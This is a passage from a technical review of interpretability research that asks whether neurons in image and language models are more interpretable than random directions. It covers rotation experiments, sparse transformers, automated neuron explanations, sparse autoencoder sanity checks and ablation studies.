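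They tested this on an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. For each neuron, they computed the correlation between its activation and the average activation of all the other neurons. They then compared this correlation with the neuron's interpretability index, which is the similarity of the five images that activate it most. Neurons with higher correlations had a significantly lower interpretability index.

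This fits the hypothesis, but there is a simpler explanation. A neuron whose activation follows the layer's average is most active for images that strongly activate the whole layer, and those images need not resemble one another. The test also compares neurons only with each other, so it cannot show that they are more interpretable than random directions. The argument also assumes that few neurons are active at once. In a 256-neuron layer, only 256 of the 2^256 combinations of active and inactive neurons have a single active neuron, and if a typical input activates half of the neurons, no neuron has to represent anything alone.

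### Rotating three image models

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* tests how the ReLU affects interpretability by repeating Bau and colleagues' partial rotations on three networks trained on ImageNet. The first is an ordinary ResNet-50. Each block adds its result to its input, then applies a ReLU to the sum, which is called the residual output. The second is a ResNet-50 trained without this last ReLU. The third is a ConvNeXt of comparable design, which also has no activation function there.

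For each network, they counted the Network Dissection detectors at several stages of a random rotation. The paper presents the counts as plots and describes their direction in words:

| Network | Activation function on the residual output | Detectors as the rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Fall |
| Modified ResNet-50 | None | Stay level |
| ConvNeXt | None | Rise |

The fall in the ordinary ResNet-50 extends the AlexNet result to a much deeper network. In the other two networks, neurons were no more interpretable than the rotated directions. The residual output in both resembles a transformer's residual stream, because it is a running sum with no activation function applied to it. The result for these two networks agrees with the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found neurons and random directions equally interpretable in a vector of this kind.

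The paper concludes that the ReLU may justify the usual practice of studying single neurons, but only in layers with a suitable activation function. The best evidence is the comparison between the two ResNets, because they differ mainly in one ReLU. The modified network classified 76.1% of ImageNet images correctly, about normal for a ResNet-50, so a loss of accuracy does not explain its different behaviour.

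### Could a low starting point hide a drop?

The networks without the final ReLU had far fewer detectors than the ordinary ResNet-50 in any given basis. This makes the level line harder to interpret, because a unit counts as a detector only if its overlap score (IoU) is above 0.04. Suppose units typically score 0.05 in one network and 0.03 in another, and a rotation lowers every score by 40%. The first network's scores fall to 0.03, and nearly all its detectors disappear. The second network's scores fall to 0.018, but its detector count hardly changes because most units were already below the cut-off. Yet the neurons outscore the rotated directions by the same proportion in both networks.

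The symmetry argument also predicts a low count in the neuron basis, since neurons without a ReLU should match concepts only as often as random directions do. But according to the paper, the modified ResNet-50 has far fewer detectors at every rotation than the fully rotated ordinary one. If removing the ReLU had only changed how concepts align with neurons, the two would have about the same number. Removing it therefore seems to have also changed what the layer represents, or how well Broden's labels fit it.

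Adding up all the IoU scores, as Doumanoglou and colleagues do, would largely settle whether the count stays level in the modified network only because of the cut-off. If the total fell with rotation, the cut-off would be the cause.

A floor effect could hide a fall but could not produce the rise in ConvNeXt. The rise may occur because a few channels have a much larger variance than the rest. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent neurons, one with a variance of 1,000 and the others with a variance of 1. In a typical random direction, the large neuron has a weight of about 1/√1,000, so it contributes a variance of about 1, as much as all the others together. The direction's correlation with that neuron is then about 0.71. If the neuron matches a concept, many rotated units could match it too, and the number of detectors would rise although the layer represents nothing new.

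This explanation is speculative, but extreme coordinates are common where many layers add to a shared sum. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that the Adam optimiser causes them in transformers, and ConvNeXt was trained with a variant of Adam. Comparing the total number of detectors with the number of unique detectors would help test this explanation.

### A rise inside the residual blocks

The researchers also rotated a convolutional layer inside a residual block, in both the ordinary and the modified ResNet-50. The percentage of interpretable units tended to increase with rotation. A floor effect is unlikely here because the plotted values lie between roughly 30% and 60%, so the percentage had plenty of room to fall.

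This result fits poorly with the simple version of the paper's account. In a ResNet-50, batch normalisation and a ReLU follow this convolution in both networks, so the architecture does treat its channels differently from other directions. The plot's labels suggest that the researchers recorded the convolution's output before the ReLU. If so, the values they mixed had not yet passed through that ReLU, whereas those they mixed in the ordinary ResNet-50's residual output had already passed through one.

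If a neuron's strongest 0.5% of activations are positive after normalisation, it has the same Network Dissection score before and after the ReLU, because setting negative values to zero does not change where the neuron is most active. A random mixture of neurons can have quite different scores before and after the ReLU, because negative values contribute to it only before the ReLU. The advantage of neurons over random directions may therefore depend on whether a researcher draws the directions from activations before or after the ReLU.

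The three networks also differ in more than the final ReLU. The researchers trained the modified ResNet-50 for 88 epochs with their own settings, but used existing weights for the other two. ConvNeXt uses a different activation function inside its blocks, different normalisation and larger filters. A cleaner experiment would train several ResNet-50s with the final ReLU and several without it, using identical settings, and rotate each network's activations before and after its remaining ReLUs. The existing results make it likely that the activation function matters, but do not show that it is the only cause of the difference.

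### Language models built for readable neurons

Some researchers have tried to make neurons more interpretable by changing the network. An early attempt was the softmax linear unit, which Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic introduced in 2022. It multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax weight, a share between 0 and 1 that depends on all the values in the layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ).

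A softmax linear unit turns the layer values (4, 1, 1, 1) into about (3.48, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04), so the strongest neuron keeps 87% of its value. It turns (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of similar length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so every neuron keeps only a quarter. A ReLU would leave both vectors unchanged. Because the softmax linear unit weakens signals spread over many neurons more than signals concentrated in a few, it encourages features to align with neurons during training.

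*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) repeats a warning from that earlier work that lower activations may hide polysemantic neurons instead of removing them. Later weights can amplify an activation as small as 0.04, and someone who reads only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly would not see what it contributes at such low values.

Another approach sets most of a transformer's weights to zero, so that each neuron has few connections. This sparsity can distinguish individual coordinates from other directions even without an activation function. If a neuron reads one of the 256 coordinates of the residual stream, a random rotation of the stream makes it read all 256, and the weights are no longer sparse. Limiting the number of non-zero weights therefore breaks the rotational symmetry of an ordinary transformer's residual stream.

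*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests an automated system that proposes descriptions of MLP neurons in weight-sparse transformers, checks them on new text and revises them. The paper reports that this improves on descriptions written in a single attempt. It compares different descriptions of the same neurons, so it does not show whether these neurons are easier to describe than random directions.

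### A transformer with eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov and colleagues limit the number of active neurons directly. Their sparse transformer has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each MLP applies a ReLU and then TopK, which keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. They trained 35 versions with different MLP widths and values of K on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, 32 times the width of the residual stream, and at most 8 of them are active at any position in the text.

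TopK distinguishes individual neurons from other directions even more strictly than a ReLU does. Multiplying one neuron's activation by 10 can push another neuron out of the top 8, so only reordering the neurons and scaling them all by the same positive factor have the same effect before or after TopK.

Sparsity raised the loss modestly. According to a formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to all 35 models, a model with K = 8 would need 2.3 times as many neurons to match the loss of one with K = 64. In the main model, 3.5% of neurons were dead, meaning that they almost never activated.

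To score a neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini, a language model, describe its top examples and then use the description to tell ten passages that activate the neuron from ten that do not. They did this for 100 randomly chosen neurons in each model and averaged the accuracy:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 | – |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
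| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model scored 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss. The relative difference is larger when measured from chance, at 0.366 above chance for the sparse model and 0.105 for the dense model. Width alone explains little of this, since the dense model with as many neurons as the sparse model scored only 0.667. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

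All the dense models use a ReLU, so they all have a privileged neuron basis. Their neurons are still hard to describe, with scores between 0.565 and 0.667. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately allows features to align with neurons, but the sparse model's much higher score suggests that alignment also requires something that makes the network use few neurons at a time.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. The dense MLP still represented the original concepts, but they were no longer aligned with individual neurons.

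These scores come from a very small model trained on children's stories, and all 35 versions use the same random seed. The scoring may also favour sparse neurons. With at most 8 of 8,192 neurons active at a time, each is active at about 0.1% of positions on average, so a description naming one word or phrase can pass the test. A neuron that is active much more often is harder to summarise.

### The missing comparison with random directions

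The score table uses guessing as its baseline, so it shows that one model's neurons are easier to describe than another's. It does not show how much easier the neurons are to describe than random directions in their own layer. Korznikov and colleagues mention no comparison with random directions for softmax linear units or weight-sparse transformers either.

The dilution argument implies a large gap for the sparse model. The largest weight in a random direction over 8,192 neurons is about 0.04, so even the neuron with that weight would account for only about 0.2% of the direction's variance if the neurons were independent and equally variable. Testing this would require changing the scoring, because a random direction mixes all the neurons and has a non-zero value at almost every position. Without silent passages to compare with the active ones, a researcher would have to choose a threshold.

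For the dense models, a study of this size could easily miss a slight advantage of neurons over random directions. The narrow model's neurons score 0.565, so random directions that scored at chance would be only 0.065 lower. With 100 neurons per model, the interval around each score extends about 0.05 on either side.

Korznikov and colleagues compared the sparse model's neurons with directions learned by two other methods. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and they tested how well each method recovers these vectors from the third layer's activations. A sparse autoencoder, trained to reconstruct the MLP's output, found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.465 to the true vectors. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. Both learned 8,192 directions, as many as the layer has neurons. Among 8,192 random directions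 in a space of 256 dimensions, the best match for a given vector would have a similarity of about 0.24. Both methods therefore did well above chance, but they recovered the neurons' vectors imperfectly in a network whose neurons are already readable.

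## Automated explanation scores for neurons and directions in language models

The description scores for sparse transformers derive from a method that OpenAI published in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023). The method uses one language model to describe a neuron and another to test the description. It requires only a list of activations, so it also works for random directions and learned directions. Few studies have compared scores for all three. Researchers later found that even directions learned from untrained networks can score well.

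### How a description earns a score

Bills and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used the much larger GPT-4 to explain it. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a course, outline the procedure. For each neuron, it has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large number of text excerpts and record the neuron's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word).
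2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts that activate the neuron most, with the activation next to each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the description to a second copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some test excerpts without seeing the real values.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

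If a_t is the real activation at token t, s_t is the prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

Σ(a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √(Σ(a_t − ā)² × Σ(s_t − s̄)²).

In this invented example, GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to farm animals. The last column shows a direction that mixes that neuron with others.

| Token | Neuron | Prediction from "farm animals" | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
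| The | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| farmer | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| fed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| horse | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| two | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| goats | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The formula gives 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones. For the neuron, it gives 80/√(78 × 96) ≈ 0.92. The simulator misses the weak response to "farmer" and overestimates the response to "goats", but it predicts both peaks. For the mixed direction, the same predictions score 40/√(40 × 96) ≈ 0.65, because the direction is also active on words unrelated to animals.

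The choice of test excerpts strongly affects the score. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample of text may contain none of the activations that the description is about. Bills and colleagues therefore also computed "top-and-random" scores, which mix strongly activating excerpts with random ones. A simulator can raise its score on this mixture by recognising the general topic of the top excerpts. Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 in the top excerpts, and is always 0 in an equal number of random ones. A simulator that predicts the same positive value for every token of the top excerpts and 0 elsewhere will score 0.33, even though it does not predict which tokens within the top excerpts activate the neuron.

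### Most neurons score poorly

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI data, reports an average score of 0.15 for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. A correlation of 0.15 means the predictions account for roughly 2% of the variance in a neuron's activations. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, scored above 0.8. Scores fell from earlier to later layers.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, or that it has one GPT-4 failed to find. OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of explanations score poorly and that the technique works badly for larger models, perhaps because their later layers are harder to explain. Scores rose when more capable models wrote the explanations, so the low scores are at least partly due to the explainer. Changing the explained model's activation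 function also raised scores, which fits the evidence that activation functions affect how interpretable neurons are.

Random directions should score much lower than neurons under the dilution argument. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so the largest weight in a random direction is typically about 0.05. If the neurons were independent and equally variable, a description that scored 0.8 for a neuron would score at most about 0.04 for the direction. Actual scores could be higher because real neurons are correlated and the explainer writes a new description from the direction's top examples.

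### Searching for a direction that fits its description

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers, proposed searching for directions that are easier to explain than neurons. The search starts from a random direction v. GPT-4 describes the direction and predicts its activations, as it would for a neuron. The researchers then hold the predictions fixed and adjust v to increase the correlation between the predictions and the direction's real activations. They repeat these steps with the new direction.

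Atkinson and Feucht report that directions optimised by this procedure in layer 10 reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The optimised directions scored higher than about 98.5% of neurons. Because an optimiser improved these directions, the comparison does not show how random directions score.

To see why a mixture can do so much better than its parts, suppose again that the neurons are independent and have equal variance. If neuron i has a correlation of r_i with the fixed predictions, the best direction gives each neuron a weight proportional to r_i, and its correlation with the predictions is

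√(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_n²).

One hundred neurons that each had a correlation of 0.07 with the simulator's values would together give a direction with a score of 0.7, even though none of them would look interpretable alone. In general, linear regression from the neurons to the simulator's values would find the best direction. The search is therefore much like training a classifier for whatever concept GPT-4 named.

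A regression with 6,400 adjustable weights can match any predictions exactly on a few hundred tokens. The final score is therefore informative only on text that the search did not use. Even then, a high score shows that some mixture of the layer's neurons contains the information, but later layers may not get it from that direction.

### Five ways to choose directions

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the same method to score neurons, random directions and three kinds of learned directions. They did this mainly in Pythia-70M, a small open language model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions.

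| Directions | How they are chosen |
|---|---|
| Default basis | The layer's own coordinates |
| Random directions | At random |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | To capture as much of the activations' variance as possible |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | To make each direction's activations as far from normally distributed as possible |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | To rebuild each activation vector from a few active directions |

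Their sparse autoencoder first computes a list of non-negative activations c = ReLU(Mx + b) from the activation vector x. It then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Mᵀc. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total activity, which pushes most entries of c to zero. Each row of M is a learned direction, and the corresponding entry of c is a latent. For the main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions.

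Cunningham and colleagues scored directions using the method of Bills and colleagues, with a few changes. They recorded activations on 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text and rescaled them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 described each direction from five of the 20 fragments that activated it most. The cheaper GPT-3.5 then used the description to simulate activations on five other highly activating fragments and five random ones, so each score depends on 640 tokens.

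They scored 150 directions of each kind. The first five SAE latents in layer 1 show how much individual scores vary:

| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number 5, with weaker responses to names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

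### The residual stream

The SAE latents had the highest average scores. Their advantage was large in early layers, but by layer 4 they were comparable to ICA, the best of the alternatives, and in the final layer they were only slightly better than the other methods. Cunningham and colleagues did not find the coordinates of the residual stream more interpretable than random directions, which agrees with the BERT annotation study.

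The groups could still differ modestly despite the tie. The five scores above have a standard deviation of about 0.28. If all groups vary this much, comparing 150 directions with 150 others gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. That is small compared with the range of possible scores, but 40% of the average score of a GPT-2 XL neuron.

Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the scoring favoured the SAE. Testing only on random fragments lowered all scores, but the SAE latents still consistently beat the baselines. Another possible source of bias is that an SAE latent is active only above a threshold, while a PCA direction is active for about half of all inputs. When they limited PCA and ICA to as many active directions per input as the SAE had, the SAE's lead narrowed only slightly. They don't describe this control for random directions or the default basis, where they instead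 replaced negative activations with zero. That still leaves a typical random direction active on about half of the tokens, so part of the SAE's lead over random directions could come from its latents being active less often.

One SAE latent, a learned direction, was active almost exclusively on apostrophes, and its weaker activations were mostly on other punctuation. Removing the latent made the model less likely to predict the letter "s" next, as expected for possessives such as "Dave's". The residual coordinate that best represented apostrophes also had many of them among its highest activations, but apostrophes accounted for very little of its middle and low activations. Someone who read only the top examples could have given the latent and the coordinate the same label.

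Directions with heavy-tailed activations were slightly easier to explain. Cunningham and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.2 between a latent's score and the skew of its activations. For kurtosis, they report 0.24 in the text but 0.15 in their table. Even at 0.24, kurtosis accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

### MLP neurons

MLP neurons form a privileged basis, so they should be more likely than residual coordinates to be interpretable. Cunningham and colleagues also applied their method to the MLP layers and report mixed success. It found many latents that were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to receive a score. The scoring procedure excludes latents whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the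 average score leaves out the dead latents.

Their written conclusion about random directions concerns the residual stream only and does not carry over to MLP neurons.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* and Cunningham et al. both report that the most explainable directions in an MLP layer are usually not its neurons. Neurons could still be more explainable than random directions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* cautiously concludes from the early SAE studies that latents are interpretable and "potentially more monosemantic" than neurons.

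### High scores for wrong descriptions

A description can predict activations on a few test excerpts and still be wrong about the neuron. Suppose a neuron activates on "horse" and "goat" but not on the names of other animals. If the test excerpts mention no other animals, the description "animals" will score as well as the correct one.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests descriptions in two stricter ways. The first checks whether the neuron is active on all text about the described concept and on no other text. The second checks whether the neuron helps cause the model's behaviour with respect to that concept. Even the most confident of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on the second.

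Bills and colleagues had their own causal measure, which they used less often because it takes a lot of computation. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They divided this by the change from replacing the activations with their average, and subtracted the ratio from 1. If the simulated values change the predictions by 0.02 and the average changes them by 0.08, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75. They found that the correlation was a reasonable proxy for this measure, and that people preferred the descriptions with higher correlations.

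GPT-4 can write wrong descriptions for both neurons and random directions, so these errors do not necessarily bias the comparison. But if it tends to write broad descriptions such as "animals", the score will favour directions with broad patterns over neurons with narrow ones. Atkinson and Feucht note that many of the best-performing explanations are extremely vague.

### Dictionaries with random parts

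SAE latents have been the main example of directions that score better than neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that success depends on learning the right directions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, and restricted one part at a time:

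- In the frozen decoder version, the decoder directions are random and never change.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, they may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder directions are random. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

For the description score, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 randomly chosen latents from up to 15 top-activating passages, then judged whether each of 100 other passages activated the latent. Half of those passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. For BatchTopK, a common type of SAE, the fully trained version scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88. These scores come from a single training run. If scores vary between latents with a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin of error on the 0.02 difference is also about 0.02.

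The researchers also compared the versions on three other measures. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single latent identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. The table gives averages over three training runs for layer 12.

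| BatchTopK version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match trained SAEs, and that current measures therefore cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. "Match" overstates the result, because the best restricted version differs from one measure to the next and none is close to the trained SAE on all of them. Across both layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Still, the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if success on these measures required the right directions.

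The soft-frozen result is also weaker evidence about random directions than it may seem. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to r. Training can set u freely, so the direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any latent reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature is practically zero, but 0.6 is still far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream. The encoder is also trained in both decoder experiments, and it determines which passages the explainer reads.

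The frozen encoder is the closest of the three to a test of random directions. Each of its 73,728 latents is active when the activation vector extends far enough along a random direction, and only about 160 are active at each token. Roughly 30% of the latents had a description score above 0.7, which is about four standard errors above chance with 100 test passages per latent. Many random directions therefore have a pattern that GPT-4o-mini can describe, at least among their strongest activations.

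Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the four types of SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found three. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of them, but only 43% when some features were much rarer than others, as in real text. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well using directions that are not the network's own, so comparing neurons with SAE latents is not the same as comparing them with the true features.

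### Transformers that have learned nothing

The second check replaces the network instead of the dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on five variants of the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Variant | Word embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
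| Randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the trained embeddings' mean and variance | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Control | New random noise each time a token occurs | Trained |

The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them with a test called fuzzing. A language model is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts, from the latent's description, whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The score is the AUC of these predictions.

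In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and randomised variants had overlapping scores. The control scored near chance, so the test can separate latents that have a consistent relation to the text from those that don't. In the smallest models, the randomised variants scored relatively low. This matches a 2023 result by Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic, who found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Cunningham and colleagues also worked mainly with a small model, of 70 million parameters, a size at which the score seems to be most sensitive to training, although they used simulation instead of fuzzing.

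A random network can produce SAE latents that can be described because text already has a sparse structure. If an activation vector is x = Dz, where z lists the few active properties of the text and D holds their directions, then multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same properties are active along new directions. An SAE can recover some of them even though the network has learned nothing about them.

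The researchers therefore measured the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is 0 if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers. In randomised models it tended to be lower and did not increase with depth, which suggests that their latents mostly respond to one or a few tokens. The two kinds of latent can have the same description score, although a latent for the word "bank" is much simpler than one for financial risk. The researchers caution that entropy is not a direct measure of abstractness and that their results do not show that SAEs miss what trained models have learned.

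The problem is less serious when comparing neurons with random directions in the same layer. Both receive the same text through the same weights, so any structure in the text can raise both scores, and a gap between them would still show that the neuron axes are unusual. If both score equally high, however, it could be only because both respond to common words. Measuring entropy as well would help distinguish this from the case where both respond to abstract concepts.

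### A cheap experiment that is still missing

Neither of these checks includes a layer's own neurons or plain random directions. There seem to be no side-by-side automated scores of the two for language models released in 2025 or 2026. De Varda and colleagues compared models' original and rotated axes, but they did not use description scores. The best direct evidence is still the tie that Cunningham and colleagues found in 2023 in the residual stream of a small model.

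Researchers can now afford to include random directions as a control. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million SAE latents of GPT-2 with its pipeline would cost about $1,300 using Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At the Llama 3.1 price, explaining 1,000 neurons and 1,000 random directions would cost less than $2, although the cost per direction would differ somewhat for other models and longer passages.

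A study comparing neurons with random directions should use MLP neurons as well as residual coordinates, and draw the random directions from activations after the activation function. It should also set thresholds so that neurons and random directions are active equally often. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.28, as in the five examples from Pythia-70M, detecting a difference of 0.05 in mean score with 80% probability would take about 500 neurons and 500 random directions per layer.

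## Interventions and circuits: whether networks compute with neurons

A description can predict a neuron's activations accurately even if the rest of the network does not use the neuron. Suppose a neuron is active on every photograph of a lamp, but all the weights connecting it to the next layer are zero. It would rate highly on both Network Dissection and automated explanation scores, although deleting it would not change any output. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about features by the evidence they need. Reading a feature from the activations is enough to claim that a layer contains it. To claim that the feature explains what the network computes, researchers must change it and measure how the network's behaviour changes.

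### Removing a neuron or a direction

To remove a direction v from a layer, a researcher replaces its activation with a constant c:

f′ = f − (⟨f, v⟩ − c)v.

Setting the activation along v to c changes only one neuron if v is a neuron, but many neurons if v is any other direction. In the three-neuron layer used earlier, photograph A has the neuron values (3.0, 0.6, 1.5), and the direction (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) has an activation of 2.8. Setting that activation to zero changes the neuron values to about (1.13, 1.53, −0.37). Neuron 2 more than doubles, and neuron 3 becomes negative, which a ReLU never outputs. Removing a random direction can therefore damage a network partly because later layers receive values that never occurred in training.

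The choice of the replacement value c matters too. Zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU neuron that is rarely active, but not for a random direction, for which the average activation is a fairer choice. A researcher can also copy the activation from a different input, so that the direction only takes values that occur in practice.

### Matching the size of the change

Removing a very active neuron changes the layer more than removing a quiet one, so a fair comparison of neurons with random directions must control for the size of the change. When c is zero, removing a direction moves the activation vector by |⟨f, v⟩|. Rotating the basis doesn't change the sum of a vector's squared coordinates, so the mean squared distance, averaged over all coordinates, is the same for the neurons and for a random rotation of them. But individual neurons can be far from that average. If four neurons have mean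 squared activations of 13, 1, 1 and 1, the average is 4, and removing the first neuron changes the layer much more than removing a random direction does on average.

A stricter control pairs each neuron with a random direction. On each input, the researcher removes the neuron, measures how far the activation vector moves, and then moves the original vector the same distance along the random direction.

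Small moves of equal length along neurons and along random directions have about the same mean squared effect on an output, whatever the network has learned. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's n neurons, so that g_i is the output's sensitivity to neuron i. A small move of length t along a unit vector v changes the output by about t⟨g, v⟩. The average of ⟨g, v⟩² over random directions is ‖g‖²/n, which is also the average of g_i² over the neurons.

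If a network computes with its neurons, a few of them should have large effects on a given output and most should have almost none, while the effects of random directions should be spread more evenly. For example, suppose an output depends on only one of 256 neurons, with a sensitivity of 1. Moving a distance t along that neuron changes the output by t, and moving along any other neuron has no effect. Moving the same distance along a random direction typically changes the output by about t/16.

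### Single units in image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set more and more units to zero in three image classifiers, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. Setting units to their average activation instead reduced accuracy more, perhaps because zero is closer to a typical value for a ReLU unit.

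They mainly asked why some networks work well on new images and others do not. They shuffled some of the training labels, which forces a network to memorise individual images, and found that such networks lost accuracy faster as units were removed. To test random directions, they added normally distributed noise to all the units at once, scaled to each unit's usual variance. The memorising networks were again more sensitive. This shows that the result does not depend on the neuron basis, but the experiment compares different networks, not neurons with random directions in the same network. The noise also does not match the size of the change from removing a unit.

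They also tested whether the units that look most meaningful matter most. Their measure of class selectivity is

(μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit with averages of 6 and 2 scores 0.5. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the loss caused by removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading. They noted that they had measured selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as textures or object parts.

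Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), three of whom also worked on Network Dissection, replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Their main example is a unit that is most active on beds, in the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a unit sensitive to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. Even a loss of 50 percentage points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points, so a unit that is crucial for one class can have little effect on the average.

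For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit caused an accuracy loss above 10% in at least one class. Removing the most class-selective units tended to do the most damage to the worst-affected class, though it did less damage overall, as Morcos and colleagues had found. A simple classifier, given a unit's overlap with labelled visual concepts, correctly predicted which class its removal would hurt most 38.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a uniform guess among 365 classes.

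### The rotated control for AlexNet and ResNet18

Each of the 365 classes has only 200 test images, so even a meaningless change to the network would make some classes lose a few correct classifications by chance, and the largest loss would be above zero. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random directions. They rotated the activations of AlexNet's conv5 and of the last stage of a ResNet18, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated back.

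In both networks, removing a unit lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. It also lowered overall accuracy more, but that gap was so small that the plots magnify it 1,000 times. The gradient calculation predicts this pattern for a network that computes with its neurons. The result also agrees with the 80% loss of unique detectors in a rotated conv5, and measuring it requires no concept labels.

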